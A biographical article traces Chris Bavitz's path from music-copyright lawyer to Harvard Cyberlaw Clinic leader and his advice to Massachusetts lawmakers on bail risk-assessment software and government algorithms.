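# Chris Bavitz: from music industry lawyer to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic

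## Legal training, music law and the move to Harvard

Christopher T. Bavitz is a US lawyer and a clinical professor at Harvard Law School. Bavitz manages its Cyberlaw Clinic, a course in which students do technology law work for real clients under the supervision of practising lawyers, and co-directs the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. In AI governance, Bavitz has written and testified mostly about risk assessment tools, usually with colleagues. These statistical tools score how likely a criminal defendant is to miss court or to face a new arrest or conviction.

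Bavitz came to that subject late, after spending their first ten years as a lawyer in music and entertainment law. They worked at two law firms and then as an in-house lawyer, meaning one employed by the company they represent.

Bavitz earned a BA in international relations from Tufts University in 1995, with a certificate in peace and justice studies, and a JD from the University of Michigan Law School in 1998. According to Harvard Law School's official biography, *Christopher Bavitz*, they worked on copyright and trademark cases from 1998 to 2002 as a litigation associate at RubinBaum and at Sonnenschein Nath & Rosenthal. In 1999 they were admitted to the New York bar and to the two federal trial courts that cover New York City. The one in Manhattan, the Southern District of New York, regularly hears disputes over hit songs.

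### Defending hit songs

The best evidence of what Bavitz did in those years is an article he wrote with Christine Lepera, a litigator at Sonnenschein. *Music Plagarism Defendants Win Summary Judgment* (spelled as in Harvard's listing) appeared in the *New York Law Journal*, a trade paper for lawyers, on December 2, 2002. Its thesis, given in the subtitle, is that recent decisions had disposed of song-copying cases on two grounds, originality and "access".

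Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants the trial, here the songwriter who is suing. This makes summary judgment hard for a defendant to win, but a defendant who wins it never has to play the two songs to a jury.

The songwriter has to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of material that was original to the song. Hardly anyone can produce a witness to the copying, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. The songwriter can show that the defendant had access to the earlier song, meaning a reasonable chance to hear it, and that the two songs share features that suggest copying. Even then, the songs must be substantially alike in the parts that copyright protects. In an originality defence, the defendant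 disputes this last requirement by arguing that anything they copied was common property. An access defence is a denial of the copying itself, because a writer who never had a chance to hear a song cannot have copied it.

The article's title names no cases, but two rulings that the Manhattan court issued in 2002 fit its description, though the two lawyers may have had others in mind. Open Casebook's *Rights Framework and Scope of Protection (1 of 2)* (2018) includes the opinion in one and the appeal in the other. It is a set of readings for Music & Digital Media, a course Bavitz has taught at Harvard.

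The originality case is *Jean v. Bug Music*, from February 2002. Bug Music handled the rights to "The Hand Clapping Song", a 1970 single by the funk band the Meters, and claimed that Whitney Houston's "My Love Is Your Love" infringed it. Houston's songwriters, Wyclef Jean and Jerry Duplessis, sued first, asking the court to declare that it did not. For the purposes of their motion, they conceded that Bug Music could make out a basic case of copying, so the remaining question was whether they had taken anything that copyright protects.

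Judge Denny Chin compared only what was identical in the two songs, the words "clap your hands" and the three notes under them (C, B-flat, C). The words echo Psalm 47, and the website of the music licensing organization BMI listed 120 songs with the phrase in their titles. Bug Music's own expert had conceded under questioning that thousands of songs contain the three notes. Bug Music replied that the words and melody belong together and that nobody had found an earlier song with this combination. Chin ruled that both elements were so common that combining them produced nothing anyone could own. He added that three words and three notes were too trivial a share of the song to count. That second reason looks a little less secure than the first, since the disputed phrase runs for 59 seconds of a song that lasts four and a quarter minutes, though only its opening words and notes match. The opinion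 repeatedly cites a declaration by a Lepera, so Bavitz's co-author Lepera probably worked on the winning side.

John Jorgensen, a Brooklyn musician, brought the access case without a lawyer. He said he had mailed his song "Long Lost Lover" to scores of music companies, and claimed that two hits had copied it, "Amazed" by the country group Lonestar and "My Heart Will Go On", Celine Dion's song from *Titanic*. Two executives, one at BMG and one at Sony, admitted receiving recordings from Jorgensen, but both denied knowing the writers of the hit in question. On September 23, 2002, ten weeks before the article appeared, Judge John Keenan granted summary judgment to all the defendants, holding that "bare corporate receipt" of a tape does not show that a songwriter had a chance to hear it. That July, another judge of the same court had thrown out Jorgensen's separate claim against Eric Clapton's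 "Change the World", also for lack of proof of access.

The rule had already been applied in *Tisi v. Patrick*, a 2000 ruling that is also in the casebook. The songwriter Michael Tisi and his backers had sent a demo tape to about a dozen labels, including EMI Records and Warner. Years later, Tisi heard a resemblance to his music in "Take a Picture", a hit by the Warner band Filter. Judge Robert Sweet found no evidence that the tape had passed from either company to anyone who worked on the song. EMI companies were among the winning defendants. The industry had reason to care about the rule because labels receive a great many demos. If delivery to an office counted as access, almost any hit would be open to a lawsuit from someone who had once sent in a tape.

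However, a record company knows what happens to a tape once it is inside the company, and an outsider has no way of finding out. The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, gave weight to this when it decided Jorgensen's appeal in December 2003, a year after the article. It upheld the ruling on "Amazed" but not the one on the *Titanic* song. Jorgensen had testified that Harvey Leeds, a Sony vice president, and Leeds's assistants repeatedly promised that the tapes were going to Sony's artists and repertoire department, which finds and develops talent. Sony had admitted that this department occasionally showed material to writers affiliated with the company. Sony was in a position to know whether the writers of "My Heart Will Go On" were affiliated with it at the time, but the defendants had offered no proper evidence either way.

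Jorgensen's one other option was to show that the two songs were so strikingly similar that independent creation was impossible, which can allow a plaintiff to win without proving access. But he had earlier described the infringement as "subtle", and the appeals court agreed with Keenan that this defeated the argument.

Back in the trial court, the composer James Horner and the lyricist Will Jennings swore that they had not been affiliated with Sony in the relevant years, 1995 to 1997, and had never heard of Jorgensen's song before the lawsuit. Jorgensen passed up the chance to gather more evidence. In December 2004, Keenan (2004) granted summary judgment a second time in *Jorgensen v. Epic/Sony Records* and closed the case. The access defence succeeded only after the defendants submitted the evidence that had been missing in 2002.

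None of this establishes which cases Bavitz worked on. Other firms defended *Tisi* and the *Titanic* claim. A more likely candidate is the copyright suit that Demme Ulloa brought against Universal Music, Roc-A-Fella Records and Shawn Carter, the rapper Jay-Z. The defendants asked for summary judgment in April 2002, when Bavitz was still in private practice, and the list of lawyers at the head of the ruling by Jones (2004) includes Lepera, at Sonnenschein, but not Bavitz. Associates often research and draft for a case without being listed, so his absence is only weak evidence that he wasn't involved. The article does at least show that Bavitz saw these disputes from the side of the people accused of copying.

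### The legal department at EMI

In January 2003, a month after the article came out, Bavitz moved to EMI Music North America as director of legal affairs. They became senior director in October 2005 and stayed until September 2008. These dates come only from a profile in Justia's directory of lawyers, *Christopher T. Bavitz*. Harvard's biographies confirm the employer and the senior title but don't give a start date. Justia also lists Bavitz as a consultant to EMI, without dates.

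Capitol Records did business as EMI Music North America, according to the docket in the Second Circuit case *Starr v. Sony BMG Music Entertainment*. Bavitz had therefore moved from firms that handled music cases for various clients to the staff of a major record company.

The biographies give his titles but not his duties, so his day-to-day work is harder to establish. The Jorgensen litigation shows some of what a similar job involved at a rival company, Sony. An outside firm, Loeb & Loeb, represented Sony in court, while David Jacoby, Sony's senior counsel, oversaw the case from inside the company. Jacoby searched the records of Sony and its publishing arm for any contract with Horner or Jennings between 1995 and 1997, found none, and swore a declaration to that effect. The appeals court had said this evidence was missing, and an outside lawyer could hardly have supplied it first-hand. On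 appeal, the defence had relied on its outside lawyer's statement, "upon information and belief", that the two writers had no association with Sony, and the court had found that too tentative to count.

Bavitz may have done this kind of work at EMI, or may have spent more time on contracts and licences. The record companies fought many lawsuits in those years, but the title of senior director does not show that Bavitz worked on any of EMI's.

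### From clinical fellow to vice dean

Bavitz joined the Cyberlaw Clinic as a clinical fellow in September 2008 and joined the Massachusetts bar the same year. The clinic gives free legal help on technology matters. Harvard's notices about Bavitz give no reason for the move.

Bavitz then held two sets of titles, one for running the clinic and one for teaching at the law school. They became the clinic's assistant director in 2009 and its managing director in 2013, according to Harvard Law School's 2014 notice of their professorship. On the teaching side, they went from fellow to clinical instructor in 2010. Justia dates the end of the fellowship to June 2010, so it overlapped with their work as assistant director.

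Bavitz was still assistant director in April 2011, more than two years after leaving EMI, when the Boston radio station WBUR interviewed them and Allen Bargfrede of Berklee College of Music about the music industry's troubles. The Cyberlaw Clinic later posted the interview as *Berklee Conference to Explore Music Industry's Future* (2012). Bavitz was also admitted to practice before the federal trial court in Massachusetts and the First Circuit, the appeals court above it, in 2010, and before the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in 2013.

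Bavitz then became a clinical professor at Harvard Law School. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Managing Director Chris Bavitz Appointed Clinical Professor at HLS!* (2014) is dated May 1, and Justia lists the post as beginning that July. Notices from the clinic and the law school at the time listed Bavitz's fields as copyright, trademark, online speech, advice to start-ups with a social mission, and the use of technology to improve access to justice. Neither notice mentions algorithms or artificial intelligence. This is decent evidence that Bavitz began the work that people in AI governance now read after becoming a professor, and that Harvard did not hire or promote them for it.

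Bavitz's next promotion came in June 2021, to vice dean for experiential and clinical education, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Christopher Bavitz appointed Harvard Law School's vice dean for experiential and clinical* (2021) reported. Harvard Law School's fuller notice still lists copyright, speech and start-ups first, but now adds that Bavitz oversees Algorithms and Justice, a research project at the Berkman Klein Center. Letters to Massachusetts officials about bail software had begun in 2017, between the two promotions.

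Bavitz succeeded Daniel Nagin, vice dean since 2015, and became responsible for supporting 36 clinics and 11 student practice organisations, groups in which students also do legal work. This work is a large part of the school. Of the 2021 JD graduates, 91 percent had taken at least one clinic, and the class averaged 662 hours of unpaid legal work per student. The new duties also included shaping the long-term plan for clinical teaching and helping to train the people who supervise students. Bavitz continued to run the Cyberlaw Clinic and oversee its students' projects.

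## Work at the Cyberlaw Clinic and the Berkman Klein Center

The Cyberlaw Clinic was about nine years old when Bavitz joined it. Jonathan Zittrain and Charles Nesson, the founders of the Berkman Klein Center, had set it up in the 1999–2000 academic year. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Looking Back at 2019-20, The Cyberlaw Clinic’s 20th Anniversary Year* (2020), large companies could already buy good advice on internet law, but many scholars, non-profits and small start-ups could not. The clinic's first students were a handful from Zittrain's Internet Law class.

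### How the clinic works

The clinic's clients are still mostly individuals, academics, non-profits and small start-ups, with an occasional government body, as Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20* described them in April 2020. One of them is Creative Commons, a non-profit whose free licences let people share their work on terms they choose.

Students earn course credit for working on lawsuits, contracts, advice to clients and submissions to government. In autumn 2019, for example, two students worked with the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on a comment to the US housing department about algorithmic discrimination. Students also take a seminar on the law behind the clinic's cases.

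According to Harvard Law School's biography of Bavitz, the clinic aims to help clients succeed "as they define it". The briefs it files for clients make the clients' case and do not necessarily match the opinions of its lawyers, including Bavitz.

Bavitz directly oversees many of the clinic's projects on copyright, online speech, start-ups and access to justice. He also represents the law school's dean at the Harvard Innovation Lab, the university's centre for start-ups.

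### Court briefs and a guide for reporters

Much of the clinic's court work consists of amicus briefs, which are arguments from people outside a case who want to inform the judges. On February 28, 2020, the clinic filed one in the Second Circuit for a group of law professors, and Bavitz announced it on the clinic's blog a week later. The brief supported the Warhol side in a dispute over prints that Andy Warhol had made from a photograph of the musician Prince. The Warhol side was accused of copying, and Bavitz had also written from the accused party's perspective in 2002, about song lawsuits. The Warhol side lost in the Second Circuit in 2021 and again in the Supreme Court in 2023.

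In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not claim copyright in the notes to its official legal code. The ruling was a victory for Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted the code online. According to Harvard Law School, clinic students had worked on the matter with Bavitz, his colleague Kendra Albert and Harvard's Library Innovation Lab.

The clinic also writes for people who are not its clients. *Newsgathering in Massachusetts* (Bavitz, Hermes and colleagues, 2013) explains to independent reporters what the law lets them attend, read and record. Two of Bavitz's three co-authors, Jeffrey Hermes and Andrew Sellars, worked at the Berkman Center's Digital Media Law Project, and the third, Jillian Stonecipher, was a clinic student that spring. The clinic timed the release for the 25th anniversary of Cambridge Community Television, where Bavitz, Hermes and Sellars also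 spoke on a panel for citizen journalists.

The guide is very practical. For example, it explains the rules that matter to a reporter who wants to cover a town board. The state's Open Meeting Law covers nearly every public board or committee with several members, though not the courts or the state legislature. It applies whenever a majority of the members discuss official business, with a few exceptions such as site visits. The board must post notice 48 hours ahead, not counting weekends and holidays, so for a meeting at 1 p.m. on Monday it must post notice by 1 p.m. on Thursday. Anyone may attend and record, subject to the chair's rules about equipment. To meet in private, the board must first meet in public, say which legal exception it relies on, and vote.

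A reporter who thinks the board broke these rules has 30 days to complain to it. The board then has 14 days to respond, and if the reporter is still dissatisfied after 30 days, they can go to the state attorney general. Going straight to court requires at least three registered voters as plaintiffs. The fine is at most $1,000 for each intentional violation, which wouldn't deter many towns. The court's power to cancel decisions made in an improperly closed meeting is probably the bigger threat.

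Other chapters cover public records, access to courtrooms, confidential sources and the recording of police officers in public. None of it is about AI or mainly about the internet.

### Teaching and current posts

Bavitz taught Music & Digital Media in most spring terms between 2013 and 2024. The seminar covers the law on creating, selling and protecting music. In several autumn terms from 2014 to 2020, Bavitz also taught Counseling and Legal Strategy in the Digital Age, which is about how businesses, entrepreneurs and non-profits handle legal problems involving technology. By autumn 2023 there was also a course on regulating online conduct, covering speech, privacy and the sharing of content.

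In a guest session described on Open Casebook, Bavitz also used the clinic as a case study of the ways a technology lawyer can help a client, and asked what it means to pursue the public interest in such work.

Bavitz's work as vice dean also covers Harvard Law School's other clinics. The school still lists him as vice dean, managing director of the Cyberlaw Clinic, and co-director of the Berkman Klein Center.

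### Lumen

Bavitz has overseen two research projects at the center. The older one, Lumen, is close to Bavitz's background in copyright. Under US law, a website that hosts its users' posts can usually avoid liability for their copyright infringements if it promptly removes the material after the owner sends a notice. No judge checks the notice first, so a record company can get a pirated song taken down quickly, but someone with a bad or false claim can also get lawful material removed.

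Lumen collects such notices, along with other legal demands to remove material from the web, and lets researchers study who sends them and why. Wendy Seltzer, then a fellow at the center, developed it in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects. Zittrain said in Harvard Law School's *Shine on* that the project exists because takedown requests have an impact that nobody can track without a court case. When that article appeared, Lumen held about 35 million notices and expected some 8 million more within the year. These totals don't measure how common takedowns are overall, because companies choose whether to share the notices they receive.

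The Lumen database has helped expose fraud, including forged court orders that people sent to get material removed. In November 2019 the charitable fund Arcadia gave the project $1.5 million to expand, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Illuminating the Flows* (2019). A month later Bavitz and Adam Holland of Lumen argued for openness about takedowns at a European Union meeting. Bavitz also published an article that year on the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to drop certain results about them.

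### Algorithms and Justice

In spring 2015 Bavitz went to Seattle with two Cyberlaw Clinic students, Jack Xu and Cecillia Xie, for WeRobot, a conference on robotics law. The clinic's notice of the trip is an early sign of an interest in automated systems, but one conference is weak evidence of a change of direction. The change is much clearer in 2017, when the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab began the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and the clinic formed its Algorithms and Justice project.

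The project studied how governments use software to make decisions or help officials make them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* gives the examples of deciding who is eligible for public services, choosing where to send police and health inspectors, and drawing the boundaries of voting districts. The team began with criminal justice, especially risk assessment tools.

Its first-year review, the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* (2018), presents the team's views, not Bavitz's alone. It divides government use of such software into four steps, each with its own legal problems. First, a developer, often a private company, builds a tool. A government office then buys or licenses it, which involves public contract law. When officials use the tool on someone, that person may have a right to due process, meaning a fair procedure in which they can learn the basis of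 the decision and contest it. Finally, the tool affects whole groups of people, and if one race fares worse than another, that raises a question of equal protection under the Constitution.

The team emphasized procurement most, the process by which a government chooses and buys a product. Many of the chances to change a tool depend on the contract the government signs before anyone uses the tool. The contract is also a good place to state the tool's purpose and how someone will check whether it works. The team found that governments were often vague about both.

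Computer scientists kept asking the lawyers what the software should optimise. A court that wants fewer people in jail and fewer missed court dates has to decide how much of one it would give up for the other, and data cannot settle that. A group at the Media Lab, working with Zittrain, argued that the debate over risk assessment tools was fundamentally about purpose rather than bias or accuracy. The review cites this argument with approval, but most of its own proposals would help governments buy and test tools more carefully. It acknowledges that this approach mostly accepts existing institutions and makes "relatively subtle tweaks" to them. Such proposals would offer little to someone who thinks courts should not score defendants at all.

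The team also considered setting technical standards for transparency, bias and explanation, and banning governments from buying tools that fail them. Someone would have to audit the tools against those standards, which the team expected to be especially hard because AI systems are complex and opaque. Researchers also wanted to examine the tools directly, but the database the team was building would in most cases offer only public information about them.

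Bavitz and colleagues presented some of this to state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, and their staff at a series of conferences called the AGTech Forum. Bavitz co-wrote the briefing book for a 2018 meeting on AI, where the officials worked through hypothetical cases. The review concluded that policymakers can become well informed about these systems when they get a chance to learn. That is plausible, but it is based on the organisers' own impressions of people who chose to take part. For its second year, the team planned to look beyond criminal justice to software that assesses Medicaid benefits or rates teachers.

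The clinic took on AI work while continuing its older work. "We still do a lot of copyright work," Bavitz said in 2020, adding that the docket had grown to include privacy, speech and other questions of rights. In February 2024 the clinic helped two Harvard professors, Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, send comments on AI to the US standards agency, NIST. That August it helped the Public Interest Patent Law Institute stress the importance of human inventors to the patent office. Harvard Law School lists both projects on Bavitz's page, but that doesn't show he worked on either.

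### Generative AI, music and legal education

In *Faculty Voices*, a Harvard Law School video for the clinic's 20th anniversary, Bavitz discusses the challenges of AI, two decades of change online, and the role of the public interest in technology work. They spoke about generative AI at greater length in April 2024, when representatives of the graduating class chose them as one of four professors to give a "Last Lecture".

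Bavitz had asked a chatbot, apparently Anthropic's early model Claude Instant, to help write the lecture. A general request produced advice about work-life balance and giving back. A more specific one produced "the balance of ambition and contentment", which Bavitz joked would be the title of their next self-help book. When Bavitz pasted in earlier Last Lectures, the model identified the themes well enough but lost the passion. Bavitz conceded that a person summarising the same talks might have lost it too, according to Harvard Law School's *With an AI assist, Bavitz urges students to look beyond the binary*. Bavitz concluded that comparing humans with machines depends on "what better means".

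Bavitz applied the same thought to music. In 2023 a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd became a hit online and prompted debate about the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial uses of one's identity. Bavitz worried that sorting music into real and fake was too simple. The examples were Lee "Scratch" Perry, the reggae producer who reworked existing recordings with studio effects, and Holly Herndon, an artist who makes AI versions of her own voice and invites others to use them. Herndon's case shows that an artificial voice can be honest art, but it is a weaker guide to what the law should do about imitations, because she gave permission and Drake did not. In Harvard's account of the lecture, Bavitz took no position on whether AI companies need a licence to train on recordings.

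Bavitz expected AI to transform legal research as the databases Lexis and Westlaw once had, and told the students they would soon face questions about combining human and machine work. They called themselves "moderately optimistic".

Bavitz now helps the law school answer some of those questions. The Harvard Crimson's *Goldberg Convenes Harvard Law School AI Committee* (2026) reported that a working group on AI began in autumn 2025 and soon became a steering committee, chaired by Bavitz and deputy dean Maureen Brady. The committee has run training sessions and sent guidelines to the faculty. A professor told the newspaper that the guidelines recommend written exams in class, with only printed materials, as the best protection against AI. Elsewhere, students may by default use AI roughly as they would a conversation with a friend. This leaves a lot open, since AI can draft a whole memo much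 faster than most friends could.

The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, adopted a stricter default in summer 2026, banning AI in work for credit unless a teacher opts out. In *HLS Must Draw the Line on AI*, Ribaudo (2026), a Harvard undergraduate, urged Bavitz's committee to keep AI out of the classroom too. Ribaudo accepted that practising lawyers use these tools but argued that students learn legal reasoning by struggling through difficult cases themselves. The exam advice partly addresses that concern. The rule about friends addresses it less, because a student could still ask AI to explain a case before trying to work it out alone.

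## Advice to Massachusetts on bail software and government algorithms, 2017-2019

In 2017, the year the clinic formed its Algorithms and Justice project, Bavitz drew lessons for bail software from a case that did not involve software. Bail is money that a defendant deposits with a court to go free until trial, and gets back by returning when required. On August 25, the Supreme Judicial Court, the highest court in Massachusetts, ruled in *Brangan v. Commonwealth* on how judges should set bail. *MA SJC Ruling on Bail Instructive Re* (Bavitz, 2017), posted on the clinic's blog eleven days later, explained why the ruling mattered to people who design or study risk assessment tools. Bavitz wrote the essay alone, while the letters and testimony that followed all had co-signers.

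### The Brangan ruling

Jahmal Brangan had been in jail in Hampden County since January 17, 2014, after his arrest for armed robbery. His bail ranged from $20,000 to $50,000 in cash, and he could never pay it. The judge at his trial declared a mistrial because of improper conduct by the prosecution. A new trial had not begun when the high court ruled, more than three and a half years after he went to jail.

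The state's bail statute lists many factors for judges to consider, including the charge, family ties, employment record and history of mental illness, but not ability to pay. The court held that judges must consider ability to pay anyway, relying on its own earlier decisions and on the state and federal bans on excessive bail. A judge may still set bail that a defendant cannot afford, but only if no affordable amount and no other condition would adequately ensure the defendant's return, and the amount must be no higher than needed for that purpose.

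A judge whose bail order will probably keep someone in jail for a long time must also explain, in writing or aloud on the record, how the judge arrived at the amount and why no less restrictive option would do. Brangan had proposed paying $5,000 and wearing a GPS bracelet, and the lower-court judge had not explained why that wasn't enough. The high court ordered a new bail decision, which also had to take the long delay into account.

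The part of the ruling that mattered most for software concerned danger. The state's lawyers had conflated flight risk, the chance that a released defendant will not return to court, with the danger Brangan might pose to others. Under the statute, a judge may not raise the amount of bail because a defendant seems dangerous, and may consider danger only when setting other conditions of release.

Bavitz inferred that a judge who uses a risk assessment tool must know what the score measures, what data it comes from, and at what stage of the decision the law allows the judge to consider it. If a defendant's score of eight out of ten combines the chance of missing court with the chance of a new arrest, a Massachusetts judge could not properly use it to set the amount of bail, because the judge cannot separate out the risk of a new arrest. The same score might be acceptable later, when the judge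 decides whether to order a GPS bracelet.

Bavitz also concluded from the case that judges have to compare alternatives. A score that only ranks defendants by risk would not have helped the judge decide whether $5,000 bail and a bracelet would bring Brangan back to court as reliably as $50,000 bail.

Both points follow closely from the ruling. Bavitz's suggestion that the duty to give reasons supports transparent and explainable tools follows less closely, because that duty falls on the judge, who could perhaps treat an opaque score as one input and still explain the decision. Bavitz did not argue that courts should avoid the tools altogether.

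### The open letter on Senate Bill 2185

On October 27, 2017, the Massachusetts Senate passed Senate Bill 2185, a criminal justice reform bill. It would have required the state's pretrial services to create or choose a risk assessment tool to help judges decide on pretrial release, if the legislature funded it. The tool would have to be tested and validated in Massachusetts to "identify and eliminate" unintended bias. One amendment required the state to publish statistics on pretrial services. Another made the tool's risk factors, data and test results public records, and let defendants demand them as evidence in their own cases.

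Eleven researchers at Harvard and MIT responded on November 9 with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that such tools "may have a place" and might sometimes improve on existing practice, but called the bill's treatment of them cursory. They wanted the state to study the subject, ideally before the legislature required a tool and at least before anyone built or bought one.

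Chelsea Barabas was a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab. The other signatories included Jonathan Zittrain, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest, and Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director. All signed as individuals, so the letter was not an official position of either university. It does not identify which parts Bavitz contributed.

Their advice covered five areas, starting with bias, which the bill dealt with in a single sentence. The signatories replied that no tool can avoid certain trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, so the state would need to set its own criteria for fairness. It would also need rules for proxy variables, factors such as housing or employment status that stand in for race or class because they correlate with it. California was considering a bill to remove those two factors from its counties' tools, which would have forced the counties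 to change tools already in use. Massachusetts could avoid this by setting its rules at the start.

That would have been harder than it sounds, because the Massachusetts bail statute tells judges to consider a defendant's employment record. A tool without it would omit a factor that judges must weigh anyway. Leaving employment to the judge may be sensible, since the judge can ask why a defendant lost a job, but the legislature would have had to choose that arrangement deliberately.

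The signatories wanted regular validation, which means checking a tool's predictions against what happened in each jurisdiction where courts use it. They also wanted testers to measure error rates by race and gender, and outside researchers to have access to the data and algorithms. An independent group, possibly a standing commission, would review the results. It would include statisticians, criminologists and people who work in pretrial and probation services.

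The signatories did not discuss the problem that jailed defendants pose for such checks. A defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss court, so the state cannot find out whether the tool was right about many of the people judges considered the greatest risks.

The third area was how courts would use the scores. The signatories wrote that whether to call a score "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math". Statistics can't determine, for example, whether a one in five chance of missing court is high. Yet the label could sway a judge, who may give too much weight to a number from a computer. The signatories asked for continual training, good records and a consistent framework for turning scores into decisions. The framework should draw on research into which conditions, such as weekly meetings or electronic monitoring, reduce which risks. They also wanted an independent, properly funded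 agency to supervise the larger number of people who would be free before trial.

The advice to separate types of risk comes closest to Bavitz's essay, although the letter does not cite *Brangan*. The signatories said that most pretrial tools failed to distinguish adequately between missing a hearing, fleeing the area and committing a new crime. For example, they said, a defendant likely to miss court because of mental health problems is very different from one likely to commit a violent crime while awaiting trial. A court might help the first person with reminders or treatment, but it can't choose a suitable condition if it sees only "high risk".

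Finally, the signatories asked the state to consider carefully whether to build a tool or buy one. They compared the choice to the rush for electronic voting machines after the disputed 2000 presidential election. Nearly twenty years later, many towns were stuck in bad contracts with a handful of vendors, some of whose intellectual property claims made audits harder. The comparison is imperfect because a court can drop a scoring formula more cheaply than a town can replace its voting machines, but switching would still be expensive for a court system that had trained its staff around one company's scores.

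The signatories saw strong arguments for developing these tools publicly and sharing the results between jurisdictions. They said that if Massachusetts bought one, it should set firm procurement rules and not choose on cost or efficiency alone. They cited a New York City proposal under which agencies would publish their source code and let people run their own data through the software.

They ended with a much firmer demand that the state not deploy any tool it could not inspect, audit and improve. Read strictly, this would rule out COMPAS, a privately owned tool whose scoring method is a trade secret. The letter has no estimate of what its proposals would cost, which is a gap because the bill made its tool depend on funding.

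### From conditions to opposing a mandate

By February 2018, a conference committee was reconciling the Senate bill with a House bill, and both had provisions on risk assessment tools, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). Ten researchers sent the legislature another letter. Bavitz and most of the November group signed it, but Dwork and Rivest did not. Mason Kortz of the clinic joined as a new signatory, and a clinic student, Cullen O'Keefe, helped prepare the letter.

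In November the group had been open to a mandate, as long as careful study came before the choice of a tool. In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues wrote that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption". They called for study and for transparent processes and best practices to be developed.

Their reasons were that the technology was changing quickly, that researchers did not yet understand its consequences well, and that its effects could be far-reaching and could interact with the rest of the criminal justice system in complicated ways. They added that institutional inertia might make a tool hard to abandon once courts had adopted it. Inertia seems the strongest reason, because it explains why a state could not simply try a tool and stop if it went badly. The pace of change is a weaker reason to wait, since it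 could justify waiting indefinitely.

### The bail commission's answer

The criminal justice reform act that passed in April 2018 wrote most of *Brangan* into statute but did not require courts to adopt a risk assessment tool. It also set up a special commission to study the bail system, including the possible use of risk assessment. The commission's members included legislators, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. On December 31, 2019, its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* advised against using risk assessment tools "at this time".

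The commission's reasoning was partly legal. Common tools predict missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violent crime. The commission concluded that Massachusetts bail decisions could consider only predictions of missed court dates, because prosecutors who want to detain someone as dangerous must ask for a separate hearing under a different statute. Bavitz had drawn essentially the same distinction from *Brangan* in 2017, and the commission cited the ruling in support of it.

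Its main argument, though, was that Massachusetts didn't have the inconsistent bail decisions and large pretrial jail populations that lead other places to adopt these tools. In the 2018 fiscal year, 12.6 percent of defendants failed to appear in court, as did 14.3 percent of those released on bail. Figures from 2016 showed that judges' decisions led to jail before trial for about 9 percent of defendants, and that 86 percent of those released made all of their court dates.

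These figures support the conclusion less firmly than the commission suggested. The text of the report gives no failure-to-appear rate for any other state, so readers can't tell from it whether 12.6 percent is low. The true share of no-shows may be lower because court records, as the commission acknowledged, make it hard to distinguish people who did not turn up from people who had failed to pay a fine or were in jail in another county that day. A good record among the people judges released also does not show whether those they kept in jail would have come back.

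The commission also worried about bias and secrecy. Many tools start from arrest data, which may reflect biased policing, and many vendors do not reveal their methods, so defence lawyers struggle to challenge a score. But the commission's own data raised questions about judges too. White and non-white defendants went free without bail at fairly similar rates, 81.5 and 78 percent. Where judges set bail, however, it exceeded $5,000 for 11.3 percent of white defendants and 19.1 percent of non-white ones. These percentages don't account for differences in the charges, so they don't prove bias. Even so, the relevant comparison is between a flawed tool and flawed human decisions, and the commission had no data that compared the two.

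It preferred to give *Brangan* and the 2018 act time to work, and for the same reason advised the state to keep cash bail. Early results were modest. In more than 300,000 cases from the seventeen months on either side of the ruling, the share of defendants in jail on unpaid bail fell from 7.8 to 6.9 percent, while the share held without bail rose from 3.0 to 3.7 percent. The combined share in jail barely changed, from 10.8 to 10.6 percent.

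Atara Rich-Shea, who sat on the commission and ran a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, welcomed the advice against the tools. But Rich-Shea told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the culture shift reformers had hoped for "did not happen in the courts".

The outcome was close to what Bavitz and the other signatories had asked for, but the commission did not cite either letter in the text of its report. It credited presentations on risk assessment by Colin Doyle, a lawyer in a different Harvard Law School programme, and Gina Vincent, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Medical School. Some of the commission's concerns also appear in the letters, but they were widespread by 2019, and its main argument about appearance rates is not in the November letter. The letters may have influenced legislators in 2018, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

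### Testimony for a wider commission

On October 1, 2019, three months before the bail report came out, Bavitz testified to a joint committee of the legislature in favour of House bill H.2701 and Senate bill S.1876. Either would have created a commission on automated decisions across state government. Thirteen others joined Bavitz's written testimony as individuals, including Kortz, Adam Holland of Lumen and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

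The House bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making, artificial intelligence, transparency, fairness* (2019), covered any program, statistical model or process that uses algorithms or AI to aid or replace human decisions. The commission would first survey all the state's uses of such systems. It would then examine how offices bought and tested them, whether people knew that a system had affected them, and whether some groups fared worse than others. It would publish a report each year and could name areas where the state should not use automated decisions at all. Two of its twenty members would come from Harvard and two from MIT, so Bavitz and the co-signers were supporting a commission that would include their own university.

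A survey made sense because the state was already using such tools outside the bail system. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, told the committee that juvenile probation and the agency that protects disabled people both used them without regulation. *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government* (2019), a post on the clinic's blog, describes this testimony and the rest of the hearing. The post appears under Bavitz's name, but a clinic student, Elizabeth Strassner, wrote it, so only the words it quotes from Bavitz can safely be attributed to Bavitz.

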